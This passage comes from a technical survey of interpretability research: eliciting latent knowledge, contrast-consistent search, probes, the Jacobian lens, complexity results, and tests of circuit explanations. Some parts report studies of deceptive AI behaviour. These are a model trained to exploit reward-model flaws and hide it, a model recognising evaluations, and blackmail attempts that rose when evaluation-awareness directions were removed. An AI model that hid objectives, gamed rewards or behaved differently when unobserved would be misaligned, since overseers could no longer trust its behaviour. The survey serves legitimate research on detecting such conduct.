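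The obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the first network's activations. The reporter could be as simple as a probe. People provide the training answers, but only for cases they are sure about. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training might produce: a direct translator, which puts the network's own information into human terms, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

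| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a fake that no viewer could detect | None | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on every training case, so they have the same loss, and nobody knows which one training would produce. If people mislabel some cases, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

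### Why more labels may not help

The labels could come from someone who knows more than the viewer. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. A trusted operator secretly exploits one of them and labels the case as tampering. A viewer who thinks of only three others notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates this viewer gives the wrong answer. A reporter that imitates a more careful viewer, who checks all 100, gives the right answer, but it would still fail if the tampering relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

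AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, and the labels those people then produced would rule out this reporter too. But training could still produce a reporter that imitates the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues also point out that bringing people up to the network's level might take far more computation than training the network did.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a training method that would work in every case they could think of, including with systems much more capable than people. By that standard, the problem was unsolved. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for ideas, they said that for each known method they could describe a case where it would fail, though such cases might never come up in practice.

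### Consistency instead of labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to work without human labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations on both. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't just detect the last word.

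The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Without the second part, the probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0.5 every time. With both parts, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

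On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one option. These averages exclude one of the six models, which had already been trained on most of the datasets. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were barely affected, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones even though its own answers had become less accurate.

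### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The method assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Its loss would be zero on every question, even though its outputs don't depend on whether the answers are true.

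The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained 50 probes from different starting weights. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

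In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the topic those views concerned. This resembles the human simulator, but it happened because Alice's opinion was more prominent in the activations than the right answer, not because of human labels.

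Two standard methods for finding the main patterns in data made similar mistakes without using the consistency condition. CCS probably worked in the original tests because truth happened to be prominent there. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar diagnosis. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge.

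### Probes for truth and deception

If reliable labels exist, it is better to use them. In Burns and colleagues' tests, an ordinary probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7% accuracy. It is harder to know whether such a probe still works on cases unlike its training examples, but some evidence is encouraging. CCS probes trained on one task worked on unrelated ones, and in Google DeepMind's 2025 comparison with sparse autoencoders, a linear probe for harmful intent remained almost perfect on new kinds of request.

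Astral Codex Ten explains why a probe can fail to detect a concept. Researchers can't train it on every context in which the concept occurs, and the model may use several directions to represent what people regard as one concept. This is more likely for something like dishonesty than for cats. A dishonesty probe trained on examples of invented facts might therefore miss flattery.

Researchers still use probes of this kind to check commercial models. When Claude Mythos Preview did suspiciously well on tests of whether it would cheat, Anthropic used a probe for the concept of being tested. The probe indicated that the model recognized the tests 8–17% of the time.

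Good transfer results don't solve the 2021 problem, though. Researchers can only score a probe on questions whose answers they know, and a simulator of well-informed humans would give those answers too.

### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. Other methods describe activations in ordinary language. In one, researchers copy an activation into a prompt and have the model itself describe it. LatentQA and activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder is trained to turn an activation into text and then reconstruct the activation from the text alone.

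These descriptions can express relationships that a list of words can't, but they may also include invented details. Reconstructing the activation from the text is a useful check, since a text with no information about the activation can't help to rebuild it. But this check scores the text as a whole, so a false sentence could go unnoticed among accurate ones. An oracle trained on answers from people also has the original problem, because it may learn to give the answers people would expect.

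Another check is to plant a concept and see whether the description mentions it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) applied this check to a model's own reports. The researchers added a direction for "lightning" to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it read a question asking whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model reported lightning, and it named the planted concept in most trials. This shows that a report can depend on the activations, but it doesn't show that the model can report everything in them.

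### The Jacobian lens

The same study introduced a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it takes the later layers into account, by estimating what they usually do to a vector h from the residual stream:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here ∂h_final / ∂h is a table of how the last layer's vector, at the same or a later position, changes with h. The average covers 1,000 texts. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the model's table for turning vectors into word scores. Suppose the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and W gives "the" the highest score for (1, 0) and "spider" the highest score for (0, 1). The logit lens would translate (1, 0) as "the", and the Jacobian lens as "spider".

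The lens gives the highest scores to words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

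The lens can also show a reaction that never reaches the output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT" right after the inserted choice, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option.

### What lies outside the readable part

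The J-space is the team's name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can express. It typically held about 25 directions at once and never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

For 90 questions that required a step the model did not state, the researchers built a direction for the concept in that step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space from changing in response.

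Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. When asked to continue a Spanish passage, the model wrote in Spanish even after researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The same swap did change its answer when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When it was asked how long a line was, the number did appear, and changing it changed the answer. So the model can use information that the lens doesn't show, and the researchers can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

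The lens has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears at best as two separate words. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readings from later layers make no sense either. The paper's title compares the J-space to a theory of how the brain makes information consciously accessible, but the study takes no position on whether models have experiences.

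### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can test these methods on a model whose hidden objective they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide this from users. They then tested whether teams could discover the objective, either from the model's behaviour alone or with access to its internals.

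The Jacobian lens found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of this model's answers, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". It found neither word in a version without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model. But the researchers already knew the objective when they chose which words to count. A team that didn't know it would have had to notice these words among more ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", so this is weaker evidence than a blind audit.

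A word can also be ambiguous. The researchers took "fake" as a sign of deceptive intent when it appeared in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, they took it to mean that the model recognized the situation as artificial. They tested the second interpretation by removing the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This supports their interpretation, but they could not have established it from the word alone.

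### Back to the diamond

The problem posed in 2021 has become easier in practice. Researchers can often find a step or assessment that a large model does not state, then change it to see whether the output changes accordingly. This works best when they can recognize the concept and know how changing it should affect the output.

The worst case has not become easier in the same way. The Jacobian lens does not use human labels of what is true, so it cannot learn to imitate them. But it finds what a model is disposed to say, which can include what Alice thinks or what a viewer would believe. If the lens showed "diamond" in the guarding system, researchers would still have to find out whether the word referred to the object in the room or to its image on the camera. They could test this on tampering they understood, but not on tampering that no human could recognize.

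## Is explaining a network computationally intractable?

In computational complexity theory, a problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows too fast with the size of the problem, whatever the method. Since 2017, researchers have proved that several questions about neural networks are intractable in this sense, at least if a few widely believed conjectures are true. The proofs are about exact answers for the hardest possible networks, so they don't rule out useful answers about the networks people actually train.

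### The classes involved

The results below place problems in four main classes:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.
- **NP-complete** problems are the hardest ones whose solutions a program can check quickly, and they are probably not in P.
- **The second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ)** contains problems that ask whether some choice works in every case. The hardest of them would probably stay hard even for a machine that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.
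- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many solutions a puzzle has, and the hardest of these are probably harder still.

### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about a single decision. Their models take inputs that are either on or off and give a yes-or-no output. They asked three main questions:

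1. What is the smallest number of inputs we would have to change to get a different output?
2. What is the smallest set of inputs that determines the output, whatever values the others take?
3. If we fix some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest (completions) give the output "yes"?

For example, OR is 1 when at least one of its two inputs is on. At (1, 1), knowing that the first input is on is enough to determine the output, so the answer to question 2 is one input. Exclusive-or, the function our hand-built network computes, is 0 at (1, 1) but becomes 1 if either input alone changes, so the answer is two inputs.

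The table shows how hard these questions are for three types of model. A decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and the diagrams here have at most one question about each input on any path. A perceptron is a single weighted sum with a cut-off.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
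| Smallest set that determines the output | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a given set determine the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no", rather than "yes" as with NP-complete problems. Here, a single completion that changes the output proves that the set doesn't determine the output.

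Every question is at least as hard to answer for multilayer networks as for the other models. This somewhat supports the common belief that multilayer networks are less interpretable, but the measure has little to do with whether a person can read the model. A decision diagram with a million nodes belongs to the easier class, although nobody could follow it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

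### Why a hidden layer makes the questions harder

Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when 4x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 2.5 is at least 0. For the input (1, 1, 0), the sum is 3.5. Switching off x₁ would lower it by 4, switching off x₂ by 2, and switching on x₃ by 1. To find the smallest change that flips the output, a program can sort the inputs by these effects and start with the largest. Changing x₁ alone lowers the sum to −0.5, so the output becomes 0. The program can use the same order to answer question 2. If x₁ stays on, the other inputs can lower the sum no further than 0.5, so x₁ alone determines the output.

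Sorting no longer works with a hidden layer, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Imagine a museum with four rooms in a row, A to D, where a guard in a room can watch the corridors that lead out of it. Let a be 1 if there is a guard in room A, and so on. Three hidden neurons can count the unwatched corridors:

ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(1 − b − c) + ReLU(1 − c − d)

The network outputs 1 if this sum is 0, and 0 otherwise. If there are no guards at first, the smallest change that makes the output 1 is to put guards in two rooms, such as B and C. A program that could find the smallest change for any network could therefore find the fewest guards needed for any museum. Finding the fewest guards is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, and Barceló and colleagues used it in their proof.

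Question 2 is harder because a program has to choose a set of inputs and also check that no completion changes the output. With 20 inputs left open, there are about a million completions to consider.

These results already hold for networks with only a few layers, so they don't show that deeper networks are harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues compared networks of different depths using parameterized complexity, a finer theory that measures how the work grows when some quantity, here the number of changes, stays small. They proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, assuming a further conjecture and limited weight precision.

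### Checking every input in a range

Verification means checking whether any input in a given range leads to an output that should not occur. Suppose each input to our hand-built network can be any number from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but two cases cover them all. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h2 is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, the output is 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which is less than 1.

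A ReLU network is linear once we know which neurons are active, and programs can check linear conditions quickly. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that verification is NP-complete, because a network can encode a logic puzzle whose solutions are exactly the inputs that produce an unwanted output.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in this proof. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, but this is little help with language models, which have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

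### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the same kind of question about circuits. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it still gives the network's output when we remove the rest of the network. In the hand-built network, h1 alone is sufficient for (1, 0), but a circuit that works on all four inputs needs both neurons. For (1, 1), even an empty circuit is sufficient because the right output happens to be 0, so a circuit can meet this definition without explaining anything.

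Deciding whether a multilayer network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. Many related questions are also intractable, including some about which neurons to ablate or patch. Many stay hard even when the network has few layers or the circuit is small, and finding even approximate answers is intractable under several definitions of "approximate".

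Some narrower questions are easy to answer. A program can find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another by running the network on each input and recording which neurons are active. It can also try removing every combination of neurons from a small set and check whether the output stays the same, since ten neurons have only 1,024 combinations.

Adolfi and colleagues also proved that programs can quickly find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though its other neurons may be unnecessary. Suppose we remove neurons in a fixed order, and the output is right for the whole network but wrong for an empty one. At some point, removing one more neuron must make the output wrong. A program can find such a point by binary search, which takes about 20 runs of the network for a million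 neurons.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) combined circuit discovery with a verifier, so that its circuits come with guarantees. Searching for quasi-minimal circuits was fastest but gave larger circuits, and stronger minimality guarantees took more time. Methods like ACDC avoid the hardness results in a different way, by not guaranteeing the smallest circuit.

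### Worst cases and trained networks

The networks in these proofs encode puzzles, and nobody has shown that training produces networks as hard to analyze. Both Barceló et al. and Adolfi et al. acknowledge that worst-case results are a limited guide to practice.

The difference is clearest in verification. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so there are 2^300 possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Yet the program proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in a certain situation where another aircraft is directly ahead. It split the problem into cases only about 570 times per network, and each proof took five minutes on average. Deciding whether about a tenth of the neurons were active was often enough to settle the rest.

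Other properties took much longer to check. One proof for a single network took about 50 hours, and the program ran out of time on another. Katz and colleagues could prove only for smaller networks that a small change to any input never greatly affects the output.

Later tools mostly start with bounds and divide the problem into cases only where necessary. In our hand-built network, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so h1 − 2·h2 lies between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct and quick to compute, but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Treating the cases where h2 is active and inactive separately proves it. The tool α,β-CROWN uses a more precise version of this approach and supports transformers and convolutional networks.

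It came first in the 2026 competition for such tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmarks included the collision-avoidance networks from 2017, a large image classifier and vision transformers. A typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered version of one image, which is much narrower than explaining what the network does in general. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem". They also note that many tools assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to the limit may depend on the software that runs the network.

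Formal questions can also be stricter than the ones people care about, because they cover inputs that never occur. If the two inputs to exclusive-or are always equal in practice, the output is always 0, and we can predict it without knowing either input. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) therefore restates questions like those of Barceló and colleagues to count only inputs that pass a separate test. This makes the answers more relevant but doesn't necessarily make them easier to find, because a test that accepts every input leaves the questions unchanged.

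### Settling for approximate answers

Counting completions exactly is #P-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer networks. For perceptrons, a program can quickly estimate the count to within any chosen percentage. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for all multilayer networks.

Estimating the proportion is much easier. If we try 10,000 random completions, the share that give a "yes" is usually within one percentage point of the true share, however many inputs the network has. But if only one completion in a trillion gives a "yes", the estimate will almost certainly be zero, which is close to the true share but doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a rare failure exists.

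Computing the Shapley values that SHAP is based on is also a kind of counting problem. The impossibility theorem for attribution applies even to exact Shapley values, so better estimates would not avoid it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. The title may suggest an impossibility result, but their main theorem is about something a program can do efficiently. They call a transcoder T δ-equivalent to a feedforward layer on a set of activations H if

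|MLP(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For an SAE, the difference is between h and its reconstruction. Finding the smallest possible δ exactly is usually infeasible, but a search for activations with large errors gives a lower bound on it, and a verifier proves an upper bound.

They prove that the verifier never certifies a δ that is too small, and that its running time grows with d²D, where d is the dimension of the residual stream and D the number of features. For GPT-2, that is 768² × 24,576, or about 14 billion. In their experiments, checking one layer on one text typically took 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The verifier can be this fast despite the hardness results because its bounds can be loose, as in our hand-built network, so it may fail to certify a δ that is large enough.

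The theorem assumes that H is a box, in which each coordinate varies within its own range independently of the others. Ladner and Althoff based their sets on the activations they got when they replaced words with synonyms. A guarantee for a box covers all the activations inside it, but a large error in the box may occur at a combination of values that no sentence would produce.

In GPT-2, the errors were larger in later layers. The search also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only reason. Training an SAE to be easier to verify lowered the certified δ by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The SAE may not be the cause, because GPT-2's own next-token prediction changed for 21% of texts when one word was replaced with a synonym.

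These guarantees cover one layer at a time. To extend them to the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every output of one block falls inside the box they verified for the next. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser, and compact proofs have a similar problem when they must allow for the worst combination of small errors.

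## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

A verifier can prove that a transcoder stays close to the layer it imitates, but not that people have labelled the transcoder's features correctly. In the early 2020s, researchers usually had no right answer to compare an explanation with, so they often relied on whether it looked plausible. They have since developed stricter tests, most of which involve changing a network's activations. Wrong explanations can still pass these tests, and sometimes thousands of incompatible explanations do. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, still found that most studies used ad hoc evaluations.

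### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events, each introduced by a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

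They also tested 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions. Two people judged whether the sentences in each set of ten had something in common, without knowing which sets were random. Both saw a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. So the patterns were real, but they weren't evidence that the neurons had special roles, since random directions did just as well.

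Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a subject. In this study, "neurons" are coordinates of the last layer's output, so the result doesn't settle whether neurons in feedforward layers have clear meanings, but it shows why researchers should check a label on several kinds of text.

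### Swapping intermediate results

A stricter test starts from an algorithm the network might be using. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. Suppose we think it computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. We patch the activations at L from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the network should add 9 and 3 and return 12. Geiger and colleagues call this use of activation patching an interchange intervention.

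A single swap can be weak evidence. Here the result would also be 12 if L held y + z, because the network would add 1 and 11. Patching from (4, 5, 0) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the result should be 12 if L holds x + y and 6 if it holds y + z. If the prediction holds for all million ordered pairs of the thousand possible inputs, and a similar test finds where the network keeps z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that every change to an intermediate value in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

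Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, in sentences containing words like "every" and "no". A known algorithm solves this task by comparing the sentences phrase by phrase and combining the results. A version of BERT answered 88% of the test questions correctly, and its activations partly matched the algorithm's intermediate steps. A simpler recurrent network answered 46% correctly and showed no such match.

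The method has become influential enough that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for the whole field. But researchers have to choose which algorithms and locations to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that they can miss a real structure if they choose the wrong ones.

### Swapping everything that shouldn't matter

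In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed a broader test, described in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers state a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what each represents. A program then makes as many replacements as the hypothesis allows and checks whether the network does its task as well as before.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the program could

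1. replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), where the first number is also above 3;
2. replace B's activation with the one from (1, 9, 2), where the second number is also above 3;
3. replace C's activation with the one from any random input.

The program works backwards from the output, repeating the same procedure on whatever feeds into A and B. If C contributes to the answer, the random activations will make the network worse at the task, and the hypothesis fails.

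A false hypothesis can still pass the test, as Redwood Research acknowledges. Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is above 6. The network then gets inputs like (5, 0, 7) wrong. If the numbers are independent, swapping activations between inputs where the first number is above 3 moves these errors to other inputs without changing their average frequency. A very vague hypothesis also passes easily, so Redwood's researchers start with a vague one and make it more specific while watching the score. They used this approach on a transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced and on induction heads in a two-layer language model.

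### Scores that depend on the ablation

Causal scrubbing replaces a component's activations with activations from other inputs instead of setting them to zero, because setting them to zero tests a different claim. A network may need a component's usual activation even if that activation provides no information about the current input.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about capital cities with two options each. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions. These results suggest that the neurons help the model recall capitals, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Replacing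 their activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the model's preference. The activations were almost constant, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12 between questions.

Scores for whole circuits also depend partly on the researcher's method. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about ablation (cited in Mahale 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*). Adversarial removals, like those in parameter decomposition, are a stricter test than random ones.

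A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections researchers count as part of it. Some tests keep only the connections the search selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of the selected components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that keeping the extra connections could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

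### Patches that open an unused path

A patch that replaces only one direction in a layer's activations can change the output exactly as predicted and still give the wrong idea of how the network works. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, and the network outputs 2B + C. A and C both copy the input x, but no later part of the network uses A. B is always zero on ordinary inputs, so the output is x and comes from C alone, though changing B would change it.

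Now we patch the direction halfway between A and B. This takes the sum A + B from a run with x = 5 and puts it into a run with x = 1, without changing the difference A − B:

| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1, patched from x = 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched network returns exactly what it would return for x = 5, because the patch uses the irrelevant copy in A to switch on B, a normally dormant path. The direction could therefore be mistaken for the place where the network stores x, and a program that searches for directions with the right effect on the output could easily choose it.

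The criticism targeted distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for such directions. Its developers replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the output. Méloux and colleagues think this settles the dispute, provided researchers say what their explanation is for. In our example, the patch controls the output, but someone who believed that A and B carry x would wrongly expect the network to fail without them. Patching A and B separately would reveal the mistake, since neither patch changes the output.

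### Networks with known answers

Räuker and colleagues favored testing methods on planted flaws, which are often trojans. For example, researchers can train an image classifier to call any picture with a yellow square in the corner a goldfish, then see whether a method helps people find the square. This tests whether a method can find one known flaw, but not whether it can explain the rest of the network.

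Tracr, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, converts a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct explanation of that transformer is fully known. These weights can be much tidier than trained weights, so a method that works on them might still fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench offers a compromise with transformers that are trained, using interchange interventions, to follow a chosen circuit.

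Makou and colleagues built a similar test for their own search method. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. The search then found circuits that differed both in their connections and in what they did. A finding of no difference elsewhere is therefore more credible when it comes from the same method.

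Nobody has a complete explanation of an ordinary language model to compare with, so benchmarks mostly score how well a method's result holds up under interventions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, has standard tasks for finding circuits and for locating the variables that a model uses. Makou and colleagues report that a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients gave the best average results for circuits, and that other attribution methods did nearly as well. Barez and colleagues list other benchmarks, such as RAVEL for locating concepts and AxBench for steering. A high score on any of these benchmarks shows that a method is good at the task tested, but may be weak evidence that its explanations are true.

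Statistical tests can check published circuits against the claims made about them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that two of the circuits it examined worked almost as well with 20% of their connections removed, so they evidently contained parts that weren't needed.

### Thousands of explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests would at least single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, like our hand-built network. In that network they found 85 circuits that gave the right answers by themselves, and an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical operations.

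They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The hand-built network shows how one neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. The neuron h1 has values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It means "at least one input is on" if we count it as active above 0.5, and "both are on" if we count it as active only above 1.5. The second reading fails here because h2 also means "both are on", so neither neuron would distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). If a third neuron signalled "at least one", both readings of h1 would fit.

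The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

These networks may be too simple to tell us much about language models. They had more capacity than they needed, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

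Yavuz found a milder version of the problem in language models with one to two billion parameters. The study followed up an example from Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tried all 4,096 subsets of each. For 17 of the 28 questions where patching the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. The study didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so it doesn't refute that example, but it shows that a group of neurons can control an answer without being the only group that can.

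Another reply is that different circuits may be different descriptions of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models copying a repeated sequence of words. The circuits differed depending on how common the words were. Yet circuits found with rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

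Mahale varied the analysis instead of the words and reached a less reassuring conclusion. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, then summarized each circuit in a short statement of where the mechanism is and how many components it involves. Two analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the mechanism in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. What the circuits did also agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

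These figures mix very different circuits. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and a circuit of ten can contain at most 5% of the connections in a circuit of 200. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, which is still a lot for a claim about where a mechanism is. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed. Both studies cover only a few simple tasks.

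Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine if people only want to predict or control a network. To find the true mechanism, they suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, looking for the simplest explanation wasn't enough to decide between the candidates.

### Good scores on random weights

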